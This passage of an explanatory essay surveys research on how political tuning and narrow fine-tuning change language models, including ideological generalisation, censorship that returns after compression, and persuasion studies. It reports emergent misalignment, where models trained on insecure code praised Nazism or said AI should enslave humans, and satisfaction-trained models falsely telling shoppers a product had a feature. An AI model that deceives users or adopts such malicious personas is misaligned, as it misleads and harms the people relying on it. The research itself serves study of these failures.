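These results suggest that Perplexity's training taught R1 to write confidently about dissidents without giving it enough knowledge to do so reliably, a problem that mathematics scores would not show. The original R1 was not necessarily more informative in normal use, when it would have given stock replies to the same questions. The results also don't show how many errors either model made, because the judges only picked the better of two answers, and language models can be poor judges of obscure facts.

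The old behaviour was also easy to bring back by accident. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. At full precision, it refused none of the sensitive topics they had found. After compression, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, it refused ten groups of them and answered a question about Tiananmen Square with the original model's stock apology. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the full-precision version but was running the compressed one for customers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Its retraining had evidently suppressed the censorship without removing it. Tam similarly found that partisan patterns survive post-training in Llama.

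Political framing can also remain after a model stops refusing questions. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that other developers had built on Chinese models, and found official framing in all of them. They report that it persisted even in "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek. Their study is qualitative, so it can't establish how often this happens, but it points to a risk for people outside China, who may unknowingly use a product built on a Chinese model.

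### Why omission is a different kind of error

Pan and Xu found three patterns among the completely inaccurate answers. Some disputed the question, such as one claiming that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others contained falsehoods, such as one describing Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The rest were evasive and left out the main point. When asked about internet censorship, one model said that the government manages the internet according to law but did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

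A reader can check the claim about Liu Xiaobo and find that it is wrong. The answer about the internet is harder to fact-check because its fault is what it leaves out. Whether that evasive answer passes an accuracy test depends on the test. Pan and Xu start from a list of facts that a good answer must contain, so both answers fail. TruthfulQA, the test on which GPT-4chan did well, counts an answer as truthful if it contains no false statement, so the evasive answer could pass and a refusal would. A heavily censored model can therefore score well for truthfulness while telling its users very little.

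An open refusal at least tells users to look elsewhere. A fluent, partial answer gives them no such warning.

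## Why does a narrow political adjustment change unrelated answers?

Gab and DeepSeek set out to change their models' political answers. A developer can also change them by accident, by training a model on examples about a different subject. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, call this ideological generalisation, in which a political lean in narrow training examples spreads to subjects the examples don't cover.

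Other researchers had already noticed that training a chatbot on one political subject can change its answers on others. Graham and colleagues wanted to know whether training on dry, accurate material that an ordinary business might use has a similar effect.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers wrote 200 technical questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base, and had Anthropic's Claude answer each one from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced viewpoint. Claude's right-leaning answer to the tax question was that taxes on capital discourage investment, and its left-leaning answer was that capital should be taxed because the rich own so much of it. Economists defend both positions. The researchers told Claude to avoid parties, politicians and culture-war topics, and every dataset passed OpenAI's automatic screening. They then fine-tuned a separate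 copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

They did the same with smaller sets of 50 to 150 examples. In one pair of sets, the answers favored country music in one and pop and hip-hop in the other. Other sets contained advice on food safety, business finance, workplace policy or food supplements. GPT-4.1 was trained only on the questions and answers, without any description of the outlook behind them.

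To measure the effect, the researchers asked each model about ten other subjects, including criminal justice, medicine and cultural taste. An unmodified GPT-4.1 rated the lean of each answer from 0 (strongly right) to 100 (strongly left), and the researchers divided the rating by 100. For each question they averaged the ratings of several answers and calculated:

shift = average lean after training − average lean before training

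A negative shift is a move to the right. For example, one extra version of GPT-4.1 was trained on questions and answers published by right-leaning think tanks, mostly about tax. Its average lean on environmental questions went from 0.63 to 0.49, a shift of −0.14, or 14 points to the right on the original scale. A version trained on left-leaning think tanks' answers went from 0.55 to 0.72 on politics outside the West, a shift of +0.17.

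Graham and colleagues use this calculation to measure breadth and amplification. Breadth is the range of subjects on which the shift is reliably different from zero. Amplification is how much further fine-tuning moves the answers than showing the original model a few of the same examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting).

### How far did the lean spread?

Adjusting GPT-4.1 toward right-leaning economics shifted its answers by an average of −0.186 across the ten subjects, and adjusting it toward left-leaning economics shifted them by +0.168. GPT-4.1 started at about 0.58, so the first model ended somewhat right of the midpoint and the second well to the left of it. Both moved in the expected direction on all ten subjects. Even answers about shopping preferences moved 0.18 to the right in the first model and 0.16 to the left in the second. Answers about hobbies such as jigsaw puzzles, which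 the researchers included as a check, moved by 0.05 at most.

The small difference between left and right means little. In another run of the test, both averages were 0.20. Ratings from three other judging models agreed closely on which subjects had moved and in which direction, but GPT-4o's ratings showed the larger shift on the left and Claude's showed it on the right.

The table gives results for most of the models. The extreme-views scores come from 85 prompts that invited far-right views and 85 that invited far-left ones, and a higher score means a more extreme answer. The last column shows how firmly the model corrected users who described dangerous delusions or plans, such as giving up insulin.

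| Training examples | Average political shift | Far-right prompts | Far-left prompts | Correction of delusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | – | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Right-leaning economics | −0.19 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.17 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Balanced economics | −0.05 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Taste for country music | −0.22 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
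| Taste for pop and hip-hop | +0.15 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Workplace policy | +0.15 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Food safety, accurate but in a "wellness" tone | Not reported | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Food safety, false | Not reported | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Some of the extreme answers were far from the training material. A model trained on right-leaning economics in a chattier tone claimed that genes explained most of the difference in average IQ scores between Black and white people. The left-leaning economics model argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. The prompts were leading, so these examples look worse out of context than they should. In the second case, the user had asked for the best argument for violent revolution.

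Ideology can't fully explain the scores. The right-leaning economics model was slightly more extreme on far-left prompts than on far-right ones, and the balanced model matched it on the far-right ones. Other researchers have found that almost any fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training, which would raise both scores. When Graham and colleagues repeated the far-right prompts, however, the right-leaning model scored 0.40, the balanced model 0.29 and the original model 0.14. Weaker safety training and the political lean probably both contributed.

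The most surprising effect came from training GPT-4.1 on 100 short, apolitical answers about country songs and artists. The resulting model landed in the right-wing authoritarian quarter of the Political Compass. On Wahl-O-Mat, a German quiz that matches voters with parties, its answers best matched those of the party furthest to the right in the Bundestag, while the original GPT-4.1's best matched those of the Greens. The link between country music and conservatism is an American stereotype, but it is common enough that six judging models from different companies, which weren't told the intended labels, mostly identified them when they chose a side.

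The Political Compass results need care because Kamal and colleagues found that training on neutral text also moves scores on the test. Here too, training on balanced economics moved GPT-4.1's economic score from −8.4 to −3.5, slightly further right than training on right-leaning economics did, and both models stayed left of centre. But random drift can't explain the main result, because training on left- and right-leaning answers to the same questions moved the models in opposite directions on several kinds of test.

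### Did it happen with ordinary business data?

The workplace-policy set had only 50 examples, but its average shift of +0.152 was about 90 per cent of the shift from left-leaning economics. The content of its answers helps explain this. They recommend pay-equity audits, defend employees' chosen pronouns and explain women's higher resignation rates as a systemic problem. Americans would recognise that outlook as progressive, though a company could easily adopt such a dataset as its house style.

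The finance examples are a stronger case because they cover topics like pricing and whether to issue bonds. With 62 examples, the right-leaning version produced a shift of −0.135 and the left-leaning version a shift of +0.131, both about three quarters as large as the shifts from the economics sets.

The food-safety models changed in a different way. One training set contained accurate advice written in the style of a wellness magazine, with frequent references to purity and wholesomeness. The model trained on it became more credulous about medicine, religion and even architecture, and it corrected delusions less firmly. When a user blamed a 5G mast for intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected the mistake, but the retrained model offered sympathy and called the wish to take decisive action understandable. The third food-safety set contained deliberately false advice, and the model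 trained on it endorsed nearly every delusion.

That last model also lost 16.2 percentage points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The other models stayed within one point of GPT-4.1's 94.6 per cent. A developer who tested only the fine-tuned models' arithmetic would have missed every political shift in the table.

The effect was smaller in Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google. The left-leaning economics answers shifted it by +0.087 (positive is leftward), the right-leaning ones by −0.039 and the balanced ones by −0.060. On this measure, then, the right-leaning answers moved the model no further right than the balanced ones did. When the model had to choose between two answers, however, the right-leaning set moved it much further right than the balanced set. The evidence for a leftward shift in Gemma is therefore secure, but whether right-leaning answers cause a rightward shift depends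 on the test.

### Is prompting as powerful as fine-tuning?

For the comparison with prompting, Graham and colleagues put five training examples into GPT-4.1's system prompt. They also told the model to keep the same style, perspective and values "across all topics", which encouraged it to carry the political lean into unrelated answers.

| | Right: prompting | Right: fine-tuning | Left: prompting | Left: fine-tuning |
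|---|---|---|---|---|
| New economics questions | −0.21 | −0.26 | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Average of ten other subjects | −0.01 | −0.20 | +0.15 | +0.20 |

On economics, prompting worked nearly as well as fine-tuning. On other subjects, left-leaning examples in the prompt produced about three quarters of the fine-tuning effect, but right-leaning examples produced almost none. The right-leaning examples moved answers about criminal justice 0.11 to the left.

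The paper recommends few-shot prompting as a low-compute way to preview the effects of fine-tuning. Its results support this for left-leaning data, but a developer who previewed the right-leaning economics set would have seen little sign of the shift that fine-tuning caused. A likely reason is that GPT-4.1 already leans left, so a few right-leaning examples have to counteract that lean. The comparison also favours fine-tuning because it used 200 examples and prompting used only five.

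### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, researchers reported the effects of fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, report that the model gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised Nazi ideology or asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave harmful answers to those questions, while the newer GPT-4.1 did so about half the time after the same training. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and Mowshowitz raised it as a possible cause of Grok's antisemitic posts.

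In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a lesson on security. The insecure code was identical whether or not the user had asked for it, so Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent behind the answers. An assistant that secretly gives someone dangerous code is acting maliciously, unlike one that supplies it for a class.

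In another control, which is relevant to "uncensored" chatbots, models trained only to stop refusing harmful requests complied with them but didn't become malicious on unrelated questions. Removing refusals is therefore a different intervention from teaching harmful conduct, even if both look like a loss of safeguards.

Emergent misalignment doesn't affect all questions equally. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found signs that a model's internal activity before the narrow training can partly predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards. Narrow training can also make a model less honest. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent and cut its score on an honesty test from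 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

Ideological generalisation starts from a legitimate opinion, such as a case for lower taxes on capital, rather than from harmful material such as insecure code. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Betley and other colleagues, covers a case between the two. As Graham and colleagues describe it, even harmless training data such as outdated bird classifications could unexpectedly change the identity a model seemed to adopt.

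### Does the model adopt a whole character?

According to the leading explanation for all these results, a model learns during pretraining that people's opinions, tone and tastes tend to go together, because it reads text by millions of people. Working out what sort of person wrote an article helps the model predict the next words. When fine-tuning then rewards answers typical of one sort of person, the model may become more like that person in other ways too, including in opinions the examples never expressed. On this hypothesis, GPT-4.1 learns to answer as a free-market economist and then discusses prisons as it expects such an economist would.

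The model may learn more than the economics because a rule that applies a viewpoint to only one subject is more complicated than a rule that applies it everywhere. Anna Soligo and colleagues, whom Graham and colleagues cite, found that the broad solution is easier for a model to learn in cases of emergent misalignment.

The best evidence comes from studying models' internal activity. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a tool that separates this activity into millions of recurring patterns, called features. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned versions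 behave better. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature directly.

Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models by rewarding inaccurate answers. In their written reasoning, these models sometimes referred to themselves as another character, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". The models received only a score and had no malicious text to imitate, so the characters must have come from earlier training.

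*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, similarly uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. According to Betley and colleagues, adding or subtracting such a vector, either during training or while the model is answering, changes the amount of emergent misalignment.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the feature experiments on four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one feature linked to requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent after the most effective bad-advice training. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. The misaligned character varied with the feature. In Gemma 2, one feature produced fantasies of world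 domination, another rigid rules about gender, and a third calls for mass mobilisation.

Those experiments concern misalignment, and nobody has yet looked for such features in the models that Graham and colleagues trained. In political cases, support for the hypothesis comes mostly from interpreting the models' answers. The right-leaning economics model entertained claims about race and intelligence when they were phrased in academic language, but it resisted conspiracy theories. The model trained on false food advice accepted almost any challenge to the mainstream, whether from the left or the right. A model trained to talk about classical music like a snobbish professor gave conservative answers about transgender people and left-leaning answers about the environment. A different character for each model would explain these patterns better than a different position on the left-right spectrum.

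The evidence on tone is less certain. When the researchers rewrote the economics answers in a chatbot's usual style but kept the arguments the same, the average rightward shift in open answers fell from 0.20 to 0.13, as one would expect if the dry academic voice helped to identify a character. But when the models had to choose between two written answers, the chatbot-style version moved further right than the academic one. The style may have affected how strongly the model expressed its lean more than the lean itself.

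Models trained on right-leaning economics also became more likely to choose "right" over "left" at a fork in the road, and starboard over port. Adopting a conservative character doesn't explain this result, because conservatives have no known preference for starboard. Some of the spread to unrelated answers apparently comes from simple associations between words.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, offer a different mechanism. They fine-tuned four small models to the left and right on one political subject at a time, then compared the activity of individual neurons. About 4 per cent of the neurons responded to the political direction whatever the subject, while under 1 per cent were specific to one subject. When they copied the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning model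 into the original model, its answers moved to the right on every subject. These shared neurons could spread a political lean across subjects without the model inferring anything about a speaker. They could also be part of how a model represents a speaker, so the two accounts may be compatible.

It is also unclear whether the source of the text matters. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on web documents that strongly activated the harmful features, many of them stories about villains. This did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. The think-tank experiment suggests that human writing can spread a political lean, with average shifts of −0.07 and +0.11. Those texts were already in question-and-answer form, which may be why they worked, because an answer, unlike a story about a villain, teaches the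 model how to respond.

### Can ordinary data prevent the spread?

Developers can take the easy precaution of mixing ordinary examples into the training data so that the narrow set doesn't dominate. Graham and colleagues retrained the two economics models after adding 200 everyday requests, such as help with programming, to the 200 economics answers.

The right-leaning model's average shift fell to −0.02, and the shift remained reliable on only two of the ten subjects, the environment and science. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, at +0.10, and remained to the left on all ten. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's original lean, which makes a leftward shift easier to keep than a rightward one. If so, the same precaution would leave more of a rightward shift in a model that originally leaned right.

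Mixing other examples into the training data seems to work better against emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues report that in OpenAI's experiments, broad misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75 per cent of the examples. Wang and colleagues also reversed the misalignment afterwards by fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples, even when these were on an unrelated subject. Nobody has shown that such a small, unrelated set would remove a political lean. Liu, Xu and colleagues came closest, but they needed a second round of training on balanced political answers.

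Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the spread to other subjects by freezing the general political neurons during fine-tuning. The model still learned the intended position, but the spread fell by only about 20 per cent on average. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which companies that fine-tune GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service don't have.

### Does this explain Grok in July 2025?

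Grok's antisemitic posts may not be a case of ideological generalisation, even though a few lines about political correctness and engaging replies preceded its praise for Hitler. xAI traced the posts to instructions, while the strongest results above come from changes to a model's weights. Five right-leaning examples in a prompt hardly affected GPT-4.1's answers on other subjects, and examples of insecure code in a prompt didn't produce broad misalignment.

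Unlike those examples, Grok's instructions told it directly what kind of speaker to be. Direct instructions can have a large effect. In one comparison by Graham and colleagues, GPT-4.1 expressed a set of attitudes about AI consciousness 27 per cent of the time after seeing ten examples and 32 per cent after fine-tuning, but 82 per cent when a prompt told it to pretend to be conscious. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues gave seven open models short descriptions of invented people to imitate. Adding a right-wing authoritarian label to the descriptions moved all seven in that direction on the Political Compass. But when Graham and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to be a market-minded economist, its tone changed more than its politics, so the effect depends on the character.

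The hateful posts in the threads Grok was answering may also have acted as examples in its prompt. Vetter and colleagues cite research in which narrow examples in a prompt caused emergent misalignment, although examples of insecure code had not.

The idea that models adopt whole characters therefore fits the episode better than ideological generalisation does, because it would explain why Grok took on a name and manner as well as opinions. But Grok may simply have followed an instruction to imitate other users, with no need to infer a hidden identity.

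The New York Times' results also look different from the effect of fine-tuning. xAI's prompts moved some of Grok's answers to the right and others to the left, while each economics model moved in one direction on all ten subjects. Without those prompts, Grok gave fairly neutral answers. If both versions used the same weights, this is a reason to doubt that retraining had already pushed those weights far to the right.

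Fine-tuning could still have made Grok easier to push into such a character, as Mowshowitz suspected. To test this, someone would have to run the July model on the same threads with and without the restored lines, and compare its internal features with those of an earlier version. Only xAI has the weights and logs to do that, and it has not published such a test.

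## Does political tuning make a model less accurate in controlled tests?

Outsiders can't rerun Grok's training, but they can change the politics of a model they control and count its errors before and after. The ideal experiment would fine-tune copies of one modern chatbot on left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral text, then ask each copy factual questions about politics. Researchers have come close to this by training older models on partisan text, and by telling chatbots to adopt a viewpoint or persuade people to support a policy or candidate.

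### Training on partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, used RoBERTa, a small model from 2019 that classifies text and can't hold a conversation. They gave four copies further training, each on a different collection of left-leaning or right-leaning news or Reddit posts. They filtered out hateful material first. They then trained every copy in the same way to spot misinformation, using nearly 30,000 items from the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

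| Further training | Accuracy in spotting misinformation |
|---|---|
| None | 88.8% |
| Left-leaning news | 88.6% |
| Left-leaning Reddit forums | 87.8% |
| Right-leaning news | 86.5% |
| Right-leaning Reddit forums | 86.0% |

These figures average the success rates on true and false items, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The copies trained on right-leaning text lost 2 to 3 points. Those trained on left-leaning news lost too little to distinguish from chance.

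The left-trained and right-trained copies missed different falsehoods, which the totals don't show. The left-trained copies were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with outlets such as CNN and the New York Times, while the right-trained copies did the opposite. Both right-trained copies accepted Donald Trump's false claim that crime was reaching record levels, and both left-trained copies accepted Bernie Sanders's false comparison of water prices in Flint, Michigan, and Burlington, Vermont. The original model identified both as false. Combining models with different leanings raised accuracy to 90.9 per cent, which suggests that they made different mistakes.

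A conservative critic could argue that PolitiFact's ratings are slanted and that some of the right-trained copies' "errors" are only disagreements with PolitiFact. A slant might explain part of the gap between the left- and right-trained copies, but it can't explain why each side's models were lenient towards their own side.

Ordinary post-training can also change how a poster's identity affects a model's judgment of a claim. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, gave models PolitiFact claims along with invented profiles of the people posting them. One openly published training recipe made models slightly more likely to doubt a claim when the poster had a lower-status job, such as line cook, than when the poster was an accountant or executive. The effect was under one percentage point, and the post-training used by Meta, Alibaba and Mistral did not produce it.

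The study mainly concerned jobs, but a secondary test added party labels to 552 politically neutral claims. Post-training made two models relatively less likely to accept claims from self-described "proud" Republicans and a third relatively less likely to accept claims from Democrats. None of these shifts exceeded about 2.6 percentage points. These models had no deliberate political tuning, so the result shows only that training can change how readily a model accepts a speaker's claims, and not always in the same direction.

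### Giving a chatbot a viewpoint

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech made without regard for its truth. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked for four signs of it in chatbots' answers: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims, and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. The researchers gave five chatbots 3,000 prompts about political opinions, then 6,000 versions of those prompts with a left-leaning or right-leaning viewpoint added. Because only the prompts changed, the experiment tested the effect of instructions rather than training.

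Adding a viewpoint raised the share of Llama 3.3 70B's answers with empty rhetoric from 4 to 36 per cent, and the share with paltering from 0 to 19 per cent. The share of Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers with empty rhetoric rose from 9 to 32 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers contained substantially more paltering and unsupported claims. These figures combine the left and right viewpoints, so they can't show whether one side did worse.

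Another language model marked the answers. It agreed with the majority of human raters 70 to 90 per cent of the time, but the raters barely agreed with one another, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The model may also have treated any one-sided answer as misleading, even when the prompt asked for one side. The increases are still large, and fact-checkers are likely to miss this kind of fault. The selective reply about Eastmere's rent cap, in which every figure was correct, would count as paltering.

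### The cost of being persuasive

A chatbot with a political purpose may also have to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies. They measured how far people's opinions moved compared with those of a control group, and checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. A model with web search did most of the checking, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

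About 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. The most persuasive strategy was to supply many facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The table shows how accuracy shifted, in percentage points, under this strategy and several changes to the models.

| What changed | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
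|---|---|---|
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 on average | −16 for GPT-4o (March 2025 version); −14 and −10 in two tests of GPT-4.5 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicted would persuade best (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on about 9,000 persuasive conversations (Llama models) | No reliable change | +4.9 |

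Fine-tuning for a political purpose made the models in the last row more accurate, which is an exception to the pattern. But it didn't make them more persuasive, so the result doesn't contradict the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy.

The researchers also estimated that, with all the most persuasive settings combined, a typical conversation would contain 22.1 checkable claims, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. Combining the settings would therefore raise the number of inaccurate claims per conversation from about one to between six and seven.

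The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but no more convincing. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also had no detectable effect on persuasion after the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy is therefore probably a by-product of demanding so many facts. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to give many facts and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. A model that runs out of well-established facts may turn to doubtful ones.

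Most politically tuned chatbots aren't explicitly told to change people's minds. But a developer who wants a chatbot to defend a viewpoint with plenty of evidence is asking for something similar, and could unintentionally cause more errors.

### Arguing for candidates of the left and right

Hackenburg and colleagues balanced their issues between liberal and conservative positions, and the results above combine the two. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) compared them directly. Its chatbots argued for one of two candidates in a national election, or for one side of a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The American sample was more than 2,300 people, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Scientific American reports about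 1,500 participants in Canada, 2,100 in Poland and 500 in Massachusetts.

The researchers instructed the chatbots to be respectful and to rely on facts. In the United States, the conversations moved support for a candidate by two or three points out of 100. A Perplexity model with search then rated the accuracy of the chatbots' messages from 0 to 100.

| Contest | Right-leaning side | Opposing side | Accuracy of the right-leaning side |
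|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | Kamala Harris | 22.5 points lower |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | Rafał Trzaskowski | 6.3 points lower |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | Mark Carney | 4.7 points lower |
| Massachusetts ballot measure | Against legalisation | For legalisation | No reliable difference |

In Canada, the accuracy gap was about 2 points under the ordinary instructions and about 7 when the researchers told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. In the United States, Lin and colleagues' estimates imply that the gap shrank from roughly 35 points in the first reply to less than 10 in the last, mainly because the pro-Trump messages became more accurate.

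The researchers tested whether the American result was specific to their system by having 12 other models, including xAI's Grok 2 and DeepSeek-V3, write opening replies to 400 of the participants. The pro-Trump replies scored 48.7 points lower on average. The gap appeared in models from many companies, so one developer's hostility to Trump is unlikely to explain it.

The fact-checking model could have been biased, so the researchers tested it too. On 207 news articles, its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the average rating of three professional fact-checkers, while the professionals' ratings correlated with one another's at 0.62. Then 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans reviewed its verdicts on 80 of the chatbots' statements, and on average they agreed with every verdict. But they saw each verdict before giving their opinion, so some may have deferred to it.

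The scores also mix facts with opinion. In one published example, the model gave 80 out of 100 to a passage about Trump's courage after an attack and labeled the passage's view of his leadership subjective. It gave 100 to a passage that praised Harris's "consistent commitment to integrity, honesty, and ethical behavior". These examples don't establish a bias, since the model flagged opinion in another pro-Harris passage. But they are a reason not to treat the gap as a count of false statements alone.

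404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* notes that right-leaning politicians and members of the public tend to share more inaccurate information online. A model that learned arguments for Trump from such text could reproduce its errors, even when instructed to be truthful. This would also explain why there was no gap on psychedelics, a subject less closely tied to the parties' candidates. But the researchers didn't trace any false claim to its source, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

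### Does training for truth push a model to the left?

These results raise the possibility that correcting a chatbot's left lean would make it less truthful, if accurate models lean left because they are accurate.

The main evidence for this comes from *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), which the LessWrong essay cites. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models only to prefer true statements, using three sizes of the open model Pythia and four datasets: facts from Wikipedia, school science, TruthfulQA's popular misconceptions, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by other models. Each reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and larger models usually showed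 a stronger lean.

The pattern across topics doesn't fit very well with the idea that the reward models lean left because the facts favour the left on some subjects, such as climate change. The lean was strongest on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values, and less than a third as large on climate change. On taxation and the death penalty, the reward models scored the right-leaning statements higher.

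The datasets may be slanted, because somebody has to choose which facts to include. Fulay and colleagues found political content in about 2 per cent of TruthfulQA and under 1 per cent of the other datasets, and the models' lean remained after they removed that content. The choice of non-political facts could still contribute to the lean, but only indirectly.

Writing style could also explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used more negative words, for example, a model could learn to give lower scores to those words rather than to falsehoods. The researchers tested this with a very simple model that looks only at short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the dataset of obvious facts, so style may explain that result, but its results on the other three datasets had no clear relation to the lean.

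Pythia might also have leaned left before the truth training, if its pretraining text had the left skew that Ceron and colleagues found elsewhere. A model may learn from such text that careful, factual writing and liberal opinions often appear together. The test statements are another weakness, because GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of each pair and may have made the left-leaning ones more convincing. A useful check would be to train the same models to prefer false statements. If they then leaned right, the evidence for a link between truth and the left lean would be much stronger.

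AlDahoul and Zaki's later results provide indirect evidence. Post-training made every family of models they tested better at separating true claims from false ones, but the models' relative trust in Republicans and Democrats moved in different directions. This suggests that models can become more accurate without always moving against the right, although trust in a speaker isn't the same as agreement with a policy.

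The experiment by Fulay and colleagues shows that training for truth can be accompanied by a left lean, at least in small reward models. It doesn't show that the lean is necessary for accuracy, or that removing it would make a model less accurate. A developer can make a model's answers about the death penalty more balanced without changing its answers about vaccines.

### How can a model get worse on politics and keep its test scores?

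General tests contain few political questions. If about 2 per cent of TruthfulQA is political, that is roughly 16 of its 817 questions, and a model that got eight more of these wrong would lose only about one percentage point overall. In Graham and colleagues' experiment, the politically tuned models also stayed within one point of the original model on school mathematics.

If a model becomes stricter with one side's falsehoods and more lenient with the other's, as RoBERTa did, the two changes may also cancel out, leaving its total number of errors nearly the same.

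A model can even keep its knowledge and stop using it. Liang and colleagues measured this by comparing what a model asserts with the probability it gives to the same statement in a multiple-choice question. Their index is:

indifference to truth = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between that probability and whether the model asserts the statement. A score near 0 means that the model's claims closely follow its own estimates (or consistently contradict them, as a liar's would), and a score near 1 means that the two are almost unrelated.

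The researchers tested small Llama models in a simulated shop, before and after training that rewarded user satisfaction. Before the training, when the information given to one model showed that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, the model still said the product had it in 11.8 per cent of cases. After the training, this rose to 67.9 per cent. The index rose by 0.285. The researchers concluded that the training had changed what the models reported much more than it had damaged their estimates of what was true. A multiple-choice test of knowledge could miss a change like that.

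The same kind of training also made answers to political questions worse. Vague wording became about 10 percentage points more common, while misleading use of true statements and unsupported claims each became about 4 points more common. The training rewarded pleasing users in general. Training a chatbot to please one party's supporters seems likely to have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

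Paired prompts can reveal unequal treatment that a test marking one answer at a time would miss. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity on request but declined to write a matching one of Islam, offering a narrower critique instead. Either response could pass a fact-check. The researchers scored such pairs for equal framing, using GPT-5.5 as the judge. Among the commercial models, Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest, at 47.4 per cent, and the later Grok 4.3 scored lowest, at 25.2 per cent. These scores measure even-handedness, not accuracy, but they show how much a product can change between versions in ways a fact-check would miss.

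### Is the effect the same on the left and on the right?

Experiments with personas also tend to find more errors when models play right-leaning characters than left-leaning ones. In *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025), models playing Republicans gave correct answers less often in misinformation tasks than models playing Democrats, except for Qwen 2.5.

*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) asked six open models how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine, on a scale from 1 to 5. For tweets that used techniques such as name-calling and appeals to fear, the average was 3.4 when the models played a right-leaning user and 2.4 when they played a left-leaning one. For tweets without such techniques, the two averages were almost equal. The gap was smaller for news articles. Endorsing a message isn't the same as judging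 it true, and a model playing a right-leaning user may be acting out a stereotype. That stereotype could still affect a real product if fine-tuning leads a model to adopt a whole character, as the research on ideological generalisation suggests.

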